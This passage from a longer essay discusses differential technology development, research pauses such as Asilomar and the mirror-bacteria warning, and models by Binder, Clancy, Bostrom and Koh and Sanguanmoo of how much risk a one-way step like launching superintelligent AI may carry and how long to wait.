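| Both of the last two | Year 20 | Year 20 | 100% |

Here, doubling the speed of all progress helps no more than moving one invention by ten years, which is presumably much easier. Uniform acceleration also only shortens the gap between the danger and the protection, while developing the protection first can eliminate it. Some protections have to come second, though, because their developers need the dangerous technology to work on. In those cases, the best anyone can do is shorten the gap.

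### How each kind of protection reduces the risk

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned Bostrom's idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a particular risk, and favouring three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the technology that causes it, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit less dangerously, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but has much the same content.

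Each kind acts on a different part of the risk. Imagine 100 laboratories that use a risky method. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of letting a pathogen escape, and one escape in ten becomes a catastrophe. The hazard is

100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.1% a year.

If 80 of the laboratories choose to switch to a safe substitute, this falls to 0.02%. Safety equipment that halves the chance of an escape from the others cuts it to 0.01%, and a vaccine programme that stops four in five of the remaining catastrophes cuts it to 0.002%. Together, these modest measures reduce the hazard fiftyfold. They would do less against someone who wanted to release a pathogen, because an attacker won't switch to the substitute or install the equipment, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the vaccine.

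Whether anyone can change the order in which technologies arrive is a separate question. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, reviews the historical record in a related chapter of *Differential Technology Development*. His best example of deliberate acceleration is solar power. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, and ten doublings at that rate cut the price to about a ninth. The Manhattan and Apollo projects were faster, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

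Bans on technologies have a mixed record, and none that Sandberg examines was completely effective. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want a technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to copy.

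### Defence without central control

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has promoted a version of the idea called d/acc since 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He offers it as an alternative both to accelerating everything and to stopping AI. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his complaint that both camps have too many plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". The programme for his talk *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists fields he wants to advance, including defences against disease, computer security and tools that help the public judge what is true.

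Vitalik Buterin has moved somewhat towards restraint since he proposed defensive acceleration. Reviewing the idea's first year in January 2025, he wrote that "we can't just accelerate the good", and Bitcoinist reports that he called for legal liability and regulation as well as faster defence. OneKey's *Vitalik Revisited Ethereum × AI* (2026) summarises his February 2026 restatement, in which he argued against "indiscriminate acceleration" and for AI that is decentralised and protects privacy. The website Erdscribe, which also summarised the restatement, describes his hope that language models will help large groups govern themselves better by making up for people's limited attention.

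Buterin's approach avoids the main drawback of Bostrom's universal surveillance, since a vaccine or a secure computer protects people without giving anyone power over them. But the approach works only where defence can beat attack. If a single successful attack could destroy civilisation and no defence exists, someone has to stop the attacker beforehand, and a decentralised society may find that hard.

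### When a pause in science would pay

Most support for science speeds up both protection and danger. The economist Matt Clancy asks whether that support is still worthwhile if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. His model, which he first drafted in 2023 and presents in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year.

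The pause makes people in the future slightly poorer and their lives slightly shorter. Clancy estimates that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25% and accounts for a little over half of the annual gain in life expectancy. These benefits take about 74 years on average to reach people around the world. In return, the pause delays the start of a dangerous period by a year. He expects this period to begin in about 2038 and to expose everyone to an extra yearly chance d of dying in an engineered pandemic.

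He explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. If the child dies in the extra year of danger, the grandchild is never born, so the year costs 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild benefits from the science, with a lifetime that is better by about 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The two sides are equal when

2d = 0.125% + 0.261%,

which makes d just under 0.2%. Clancy's fuller models give 0.15% or, with a more realistic treatment of health, 0.13%. Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. So if extinction is left aside, a pause pays only if engineered pandemics would on average kill a larger share of humanity every year than covid did in 2021.

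The available forecasts are much lower. Clancy takes them from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. Half were specialists, and half were "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting near-term events. The last row of the table shows how valuable the long-run future would need to be for a pause to be worthwhile, measured in years of the whole world's present well-being.

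| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra extinction risk per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Future value that justifies a pause | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 470 years |

Counting only deaths, even the specialists' forecast is less than a third of the level at which a pause would be worthwhile. Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and the specialists' forecast lowers this only to 48 times.

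Accounting for extinction changes the answer. If the future is worth anything like a billion years of the present, a pause is worthwhile on either forecast. By Thorstad's formula, someone who expects a one-in-six risk of catastrophe in every future century should value the future at about 500 years of the present. That is just enough to justify a pause on the specialists' forecast, but far too little on the superforecasters' forecast.

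Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI were also 14 times as worried about natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes, as those least worried about AI, which suggests that some people are pessimistic in general. This is reasonable evidence of bias, but it's not strong enough to settle a disagreement in which one estimate of extinction risk is over 140 times the other. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

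The result also depends on an assumption about how the danger ends. The main model assumes a 2% chance each year that something other than ordinary science, such as transformative AI, ends it, so delaying the start of the danger reduces the time spent in it. But if science itself ends the danger, a pause in science delays that too. Clancy notes that researchers turned quickly to covid, and that the specialists expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall by nearly 70% after 2050. A pause may also come too late to help if the dangerous knowledge has already been published.

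He puts the chance that the specialists are right at 25%, the chance that it isn't too late at 50%, and the chance that faster science can't end the danger sooner at 50%. Multiplied, these give about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He admits that the losses in that case could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he doesn't do the calculation because he distrusts models so far from experience. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the size of the future would find that calculation harder to dismiss. The result would depend heavily on an equally likely case, in which faster science brings the danger forward but also ends it sooner.

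One of Clancy's side calculations supports the case for developing protection first. In his model the dangerous period lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early makes it 2% longer. Faster science would therefore leave extinction risk unchanged if the extra year of research also made every later year about 2% safer. Clancy estimates that a year of general scientific research reduces ordinary mortality by only 0.26%. Research aimed at stopping pandemics might well reach 2%, though nobody has measured it. Clancy himself recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both.

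### Recombinant DNA: stopping and starting again

Biologists once stopped a promising line of research, agreed on safeguards and then resumed it. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and multiply it inside bacteria. Their usual host was a strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread.

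In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Several of them were asking for limits on their own research, and as far as anyone knows, everybody put off the experiments.

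About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. They recommended secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The NIH turned this into detailed rules in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. It began to relax the rules at the end of 1978, after years without a known illness from the research and tests that suggested the danger was smaller than feared. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

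The full pause lasted seven months, and less than two years passed between the letter and the rules. Agreement was possible partly because few laboratories could do the work. Public bodies also paid for most of it and could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored the rules. Graded containment helped too, because nearly every researcher could start some work immediately and the debate shifted to which containment level each experiment needed.

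The case is good evidence that a pause can be short and require little sacrifice. It doesn't show that a pause can prevent a catastrophe, since the feared danger turned out to be small. The organisers also largely set aside deliberate misuse, which containment does little to prevent.

The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA are a weaker precedent for technologies with many commercial developers. They applied to researchers the NIH funded, while companies followed them voluntarily. In 1978, a Harvard team racing to produce human insulin in bacteria travelled to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the containment requirements. Genentech, then a new company, made it first using a chemically synthesized gene, which the rules did not cover. Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should agree on limits early, while most of them work for public institutions, because it would be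 too late once companies dominated a field.

The number of groups able to act matters as well as money. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning groups each judge separately whether to do something harmful, and one mistaken judgement is enough for the harm to happen. If each group has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten groups and over 99% with a hundred.

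### Mirror-image bacteria: stopping before the technology exists

Mirror-image bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that people might be able to make them within 10 to 30 years, and that the bacteria could evade many of the body's defences. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that the warning was unusual because some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, and because it came at least a decade before anyone could build it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for US legislators, describes the warning as a call for a moratorium and a public dialogue.

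Some scientists thought the warning was one-sided. One critic, quoted in a news item from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), objected that it said too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Others disagree about where research should stop, and the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) points to two articles in *Nature* in which researchers argued about this. BBC Science Focus explains that individual mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because they seem to last longer in the body. A ban that covered them would give up this benefit.

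Several organisations have since taken up the warning. A statement signed at a biotechnology conference in 2025 said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that mirror life still did not exist in November 2026 and repeats the estimate of 10 to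 30 years.

This case shows that experts can identify a danger early and that some will speak against their own research interests. Whether the restraint will last is unknown, because nobody has yet had to give up something they could build. Conditions for restraint are also unusually favourable here, because the work would be long and expensive, few people want the organism itself, and most of the medical benefit might come from the molecules alone. AI companies are in nearly the opposite position because they can sell each more capable system, so proposals to pace AI can't rely on the same restraint.

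The burden of proof also differs. At Asilomar, scientists expected to resume their research and discussed how. The 2025 statement allows work to resume only with evidence of safety, which may never come. Never resuming would be a small loss for an organism with few uses, but investors in a profitable technology would fight the same condition much harder.

### Telling protection from danger

Changing the order of inventions requires knowing which ones are protective. In a 1955 passage that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques are too closely mixed for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs", and that attempts to keep military science apart from the rest succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years might now be very valuable if transformative AI could arrive soon and change what defences are possible.

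The physicist Michael Nielsen finds labels such as "protective" and "dangerous" unreliable. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. A vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to their own side. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) adds that well-informed people often think a technology's classification is obvious but disagree about what it is. For example, Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which Bostrom hoped would arrive early enough to reduce the danger from self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, though he finds it plausible that using superintelligence for protection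 will prove essential.

Even people whose job is to spot military uses can miss them. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

Sandberg accepts that such predictions often fail but thinks some are fairly safe. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. His clearest example of protection is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Researchers began developing it before any quantum computer was powerful enough to break existing codes. It acts directly on a known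 problem and has few other uses. Nielsen recommends asking several independent groups to assess each technology, and repeating the assessment as circumstances change.

These replies justify a narrower strategy than Bostrom's. Funders can reasonably back direct protection against specific dangers, such as better vaccines or stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. They have much less reason to be confident about backing general-purpose technologies, because a mistake could speed up the danger they meant to prevent.

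### When a delay moves the work elsewhere

A delay in one country may only send researchers to another. In 1996, the US Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders carried on, some states funded the research themselves to keep researchers from leaving, and the field continued around the world. Restrictions can also stop responsible people more than irresponsible ones. Sandberg observes that drug laws greatly reduced scientific research on the banned substances while criminals went on inventing new ones. If only careful developers obey a pause, the technology may arrive only slightly later and be built by careless ones.

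Nielsen replies that an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also argues that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition seems to have prevented or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without any law against them. And a technology with many developers may still depend on a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for making computer chips, and since 2018 the US government has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks competitors could eventually copy the machines but might need well over a decade to do it.

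The value of such a delay depends on what happens during it. In the example at the start of this section, delaying the danger by five years raises the chance of survival from 82% to 86%, even if the work only moves abroad and finishes there. The gain disappears if the restrictions also drive away the people developing the protection and delay it by five years too.

Speeding up protection largely avoids the problem of persuading rivals to stop, because a vaccine developed in one country can protect people in another. The unilateralist's curse then works in reverse, since one funder is enough to get a good project started. If ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of recognising a good defensive project, the chance that at least one supports it is about 89%. Sandberg also expects less resistance, because researchers welcome new grants but fight cuts to existing ones. He warns that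 this advantage disappears when the money for protection comes out of someone else's budget.

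## How much risk a one-way step may carry, before and after safety

Safety measures rarely make a dangerous step completely safe, and while people develop these measures, they remain exposed to other dangers. At some point they have to decide that the remaining risk is low enough to take the step. Gan credits Damon Binder with a simple way of finding that point. In 2021, Binder modelled when humanity should deploy a superintelligent AI system. He noted that the same trade-off arises with other steps that could end an existing danger but might themselves be catastrophic, such as a large geoengineering project to stop climate change.

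### When another year of waiting stops paying

Binder's only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity gets through. If it takes the step and the step succeeds, the danger is over for good. If the step fails, humanity dies out. Until then it faces a background hazard of d a year from everything else, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Let p be the chance that the step would fail if humanity took it after t years. Humanity has to survive those years and the step then has to succeed, so its overall chance is

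W = e^(−dt) × (1 − p).

Suppose research cuts p by a proportion k each year. One more year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the step by a proportion d. It also raises the chance that the step succeeds by about kp, which is a proportional gain of kp/(1 − p). Waiting makes sense while the gain exceeds the loss, and the best time to act is when the two are equal:

p/(1 − p) = d/k.

If the background hazard (d) is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the step's remaining risk each year (k), then d/k is 0.01, so humanity should take the step when its risk has fallen to about 1%. The table assumes that the risk starts at 10%.

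| Years of waiting | Risk of the step | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The best wait is 23 years, but waiting 10 or 50 years instead adds less than two percentage points to the total risk. With a 23-year wait, more than two thirds of the total risk comes from waiting and the rest from the step.

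Waiting more than about 105 years could not be worthwhile here. By then humanity's chance of having survived would be down to 90%, so even a perfectly safe step would be no improvement on acting immediately. Binder also points out that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually take the step, however dangerous it is, because it is otherwise certain to die out.

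The result depends as much on k as on the hazard, and nobody knows what k is. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the acceptable risk rises to 9% and the best wait falls to under 10 years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a far more optimistic figure, in which a year of safety research multiplies the hazard from every later AI model by about 0.36. If research reduced the risk of Binder's step that quickly, humanity should wait until the risk was about 0.1%, which would take four and a half years. The best wait is therefore short when research is very productive, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and also when research is nearly useless, because waiting gains little.

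Gan uses a more general version of the same condition, which Bostrom also uses in his 2026 work on AI timing. Let A be the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, m the proportion of it that a month of research removes, and w the hazard of standing still for that month. A month's pause then reduces the cumulative hazard by about

mA − w.

At the start of Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, so the first month does about fifty times as much good as harm. Unlike the background hazard in Binder's model, w comes from AI systems already in use and rises as they improve, so a late pause does less good than an early one.

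### Before and after safety

Under the two-stage strategy, a one-way step may carry less risk in the second stage than in the first. Binder's formula shows how much less, given an estimate of the hazard that would remain once humanity had dealt with the dangers it creates for itself.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have already survived to limit the natural part of extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a natural hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true hazard is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so a higher hazard is unlikely but possible. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and if we count its whole record, the same one-in-ten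 standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

A species' long record of survival is evidence of a low hazard, even though only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which a species becomes capable of science partly by chance. If the hazard were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually fast, and they would find a short history behind them. When science depends on a single chance event, correcting for this selection effect raises the limits on the hazard by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if science always takes a fixed and very long time to develop, but they think this is implausible because chance affects nearly all biological and cultural change.

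Suppose humanity has become safe and faces only natural hazards, with a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. If k is still 10%, the acceptable risk of a further step falls from about 1% to about 1 in 87,000.

Binder left out the other costs of delay, but one can add them as an illustration. If each year of waiting also loses a proportion c of what success would be worth, c simply adds to the hazard, and the condition becomes

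p/(1 − p) = (d + c)/k.

The table applies this to a step whose risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year.

| What makes waiting costly | d + c, per year | Acceptable risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety: a hazard of 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| After safety: natural hazards only | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 91 years |
| No hazard, only galaxies passing out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 177 years |
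| Before safety, with a 1% discount rate | 1.1% | 9.9% | About a month |
| After safety, with a 1% discount rate | 1.0% | 9.1% | 1 year |

Becoming safe makes the standard about 870 times stricter but the wait only four times longer, because research at this rate halves the risk every seven years. A very strict standard therefore doesn't have to mean waiting millennia. The last two rows give the strategy less support. At a discount rate of 1% a year, becoming safe hardly changes the acceptable risk, so a strict standard is justified only if waiting loses little value as well as being safe.

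The same numbers can be used to compare taking the step before and after reaching safety. If humanity takes the step before it is safe, at the best time, it has a 96.7% chance of surviving. Becoming safe by other means first gives it a better chance if doing so takes less than about 33 years at the present hazard. Someone who thinks safety without the step would take a century should prefer to take the step first. Several writers expect superintelligent AI to be the main source of safety, so the disagreement over when to build it may really be about how long it would take to become safe without it.

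The figure of 1 in 87,000 is optimistic in one way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their method gives no guarantee about dangers that earlier humans never faced, and people will still know how to make weapons and pathogens after the dangerous period. If these weapons and pathogens added a hazard of only 1 in 100,000 a year, the acceptable risk would rise to about 1 in 9,000. Using the most secure of the natural limits, 1 in 14,000 a year, would raise the acceptable risk to 1 in 1,400 and shorten the wait to 49 years.

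In another respect, the figure allows too much risk, because Binder gives no value to anything before the step succeeds. That is reasonable if the alternative is near-certain extinction, but a civilisation that is already safe may also be a good place to live. It would have more to lose from a failed step and less to gain from a successful one, and it might decide never to take the step.

### Why some actors would go ahead sooner

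Most governments care more about their own survival, or that of their people and values, than about the survival of the species. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would put 1% into the formula, where humanity should put 0.1%. It would then accept a risk of about 9% from the step. If the step's risk started at 10%, this government would act within a year, although waiting 23 years would be best for everyone else.

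Binder concludes that spreading a method for making the step safer could increase the total danger if it reduced the risk to a level that a self-interested actor would accept but humanity should not. With the figures above, that range is 1% to 9%.

Whether this happens depends on who would otherwise have acted first. Suppose a careful group's AI system would carry a 5% risk today and a threatened government's would carry a 60% risk, with both risks falling by 10% a year. If the group keeps its methods secret, it is ready to act after 16 years, about three years before the government's risk falls to 9%. The total risk to humanity, including the risk from waiting, is then 2.6%. If the group publishes its methods, the government acts immediately, at a risk of 5%.

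Suppose instead that the government's risk started at 40%. It would be willing to act after about 15 years, before the careful group was ready, and the total risk would be over 10%. Publishing would cut this to 5%. So Binder's warning is a reason for the leading developer to think about whom it is helping, but it doesn't justify keeping safety methods secret in general. A developer that cannot stay ahead for long should probably share them.

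*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states racing to develop a dangerous technology, reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. When competitors hold back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer leads them to take more risks. This response, which economists call risk compensation, cancels some of the benefit or even reverses it.

### Where the formula misleads

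Binder's condition compares waiting one more year with acting now, so it can give the wrong answer when progress is uneven. Suppose research on a step with a 10% risk makes no progress for 20 years, and then a discovery cuts the risk to 1%. Anyone who applied the condition during the stall would see no gain from waiting and act at once, with a 90% chance of success. Waiting for the discovery would have raised that chance to 97%. Binder acknowledges that his condition identifies only a local optimum.

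Progress may also stop for good. If research can remove only half of the 10% risk, a civilisation that is not yet safe should act after 17 years, at a risk of 5.9%. Under the same formula, a safe civilisation would wait 84 years and then take a step with a 5% chance of ending everything, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy meant to avoid such gambles. But at the natural rate, other hazards would take about 45,000 years to add up to a 5% risk, so a safe civilisation could spend a very long time looking for another method before it had to accept that none existed.

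A rising background hazard, by contrast, favors taking the step sooner. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, says further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every ten years, humanity should wait only 14 years and accept a 2.5% risk from the step. This is a reason to work on the hazard as well as the step, because keeping the hazard down gives researchers more time.

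The most awkward case is a risk that people can learn about only by taking it. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if regulators discover AI's harms through real use, society should generally adopt it faster, so that people can find the harms and respond. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. They also find that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should be slower to adopt a technology that promises faster growth.

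Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that people can notice and correct, but much weaker for a step whose failure would leave nobody to learn from it. If a large step can be broken into small ones, though, people may learn something about the later steps from the early ones at little risk, and the question becomes how fast to take them.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Nobody knows whether the technology is good, so that society gains more as the scale increases, or bad, so that society loses more. People learn something about this by scaling up, which risks entrenching a harmful technology, and also just by waiting, which delays any benefits.

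The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, perhaps much more. It also takes more risk than society would like, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how reckless it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets a maximum scale, which never falls but rises faster or slower as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing up to that maximum and may not exceed it. The limit is the scale the regulator would choose, given only its own information, if it controlled the technology itself.

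They prove that no other policy has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better for society than the regulator's own choice, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. The harder part is to show that the speed limit never does worse. A firm may stop short of the limit, but it is more willing to gamble than society is, so if it thinks it better to hold back, society has at least as much reason to want it to.

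Suppose that society would gain 10 from scaling up a technology if it is good and lose 10 if it is bad, while the firm would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above 50%, but the firm would go ahead at anything above about 17%. A regulator who puts the chance at 40% keeps the limit in place, stopping a firm that would otherwise go ahead.

If the regulator thinks the technology has a 60% chance of being good, it raises the limit, for an expected gain of 2. Suppose the firm also has private tests with a one-in-four chance of bad news, which would lower that chance to 10%. After bad news the firm stops voluntarily, which spares society an expected loss of 8. This raises the overall expected gain from 2 to 4. The firm might also go ahead after learning something that lowers the chance to 30%. That would be a mistake, but the regulator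 would have made it too, because it did not have this information.

A looser limit would let a sufficiently reckless firm go too far, while a tax on scaling up might lead a firm with little to gain to hold back a technology it had good reason to think was safe. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors that dealt only with learning by doing, compared policies of this kind to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a new technology under supervision.

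Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the regulator would also never have reason to replace the adaptive limit partway through, and that no other policy with the best possible worst case has this property. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down just to influence them.

The guarantee covers the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but it doesn't protect against a regulator who badly underestimates a danger and so sets the limit too high. The right limit also depends on the stakes. If a bad technology would do a hundred times as much harm as a good one would do good, the regulator should allow a technology only when its chance of causing harm is below about 1%. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be and who should set them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause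 on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up.

So far, waiting helps only because people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo then let a bad technology become good over time, as researchers develop safeguards or governments pass laws. They assume this happens no faster at a large scale than at a small one, since widespread harms may be harder to fix. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, but the regulator must recalculate it to account for the protection people can build in the meantime.

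The wait can be much longer if deployment makes harm permanent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a technology is bad, with gains and losses of equal size, and that safeguards reduce this chance by 10% a year. If work on safeguards could continue just as well after deployment, the regulator could lift the limit once the chance of harm fell below 50%, in just under two years. If deployment made any remaining harm permanent, a regulator with a 5% discount rate should wait about 13 years, until the chance of harm was one in six. At a discount rate of 1%, the wait would be 26 years and the chance of harm under 5%.

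## What delay costs people alive today

Binder's rule is based only on whether humanity survives. In the first example, it leads to a 23-year wait, during which about 1.4 billion people would die of ordinary causes. On an impersonal view, little is lost, because later generations replace them. On a person-affecting view, those who die lose whatever the step would have given them, and later births don't make up for that loss.

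Bostrom raised this problem in 2003, in the same paper that judged a one-percentage-point reduction in risk to be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If no one alive today will live to see humanity settle space, he wrote, sudden extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life on average. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would no longer come before everything else. If people alive today have some chance of living long enough, perhaps because of medicine that stops ageing, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the danger that a catastrophe kills them first against the danger that they die of old age first.

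### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs this trade-off for AI. He assumes that a successful launch of superintelligent AI would soon lead to medicine that makes old people young again. Everyone would then have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Without such medicine, the average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years.

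Bostrom compares building such AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this to the comparison some critics make with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy.

His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. The launch is then worthwhile if

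x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the limit falls to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on how much AI improves medicine.

The acceptable risk of extinction also depends on who receives the treatment. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspects that only billionaires would. If half of humanity received it, the acceptable risk would still be 94%, but if only one person in a hundred did, it would be 25%. Another commenter points out that AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death. If a launch has a 5% chance of giving people 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the acceptable risk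 of extinction falls from 97% to 87%.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

People may be able to launch later, at a lower risk. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r while people go on dying at the rate m₀. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, but it uses each person's own chance of dying, 2.5% a year, instead of the hazard to humanity. When research removes 10% of the risk each year, the acceptable risk is 19%, compared with about 1% under Binder's rule with a background hazard of 0.1%. The table shows Bostrom's best waits for four starting risks and the acceptable risk that follows from his formula.

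| Risk removed each year | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 97% |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

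Waiting more than a few years is worthwhile only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. Even then, the justified wait is far shorter than Bostrom's 2003 exchange rate between delay and risk would support.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Discounting can make delay easier to justify for people alive today, although it made delay harder to justify on the impersonal view. This is because most of a launch's benefits are centuries away, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades. With no safety progress, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

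The better life would be after the launch, the more reason people have to hurry. With the same 3% discount rate, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life becomes twice as good and to 4.1 if it becomes ten times as good. The acceptable risk rises from 15% to 25% and then 32%, but it never exceeds 34%, however good life becomes. Once the improvement is large enough, people do best by maximising their chance of living to enjoy it, and waiting for safer AI can improve that chance.

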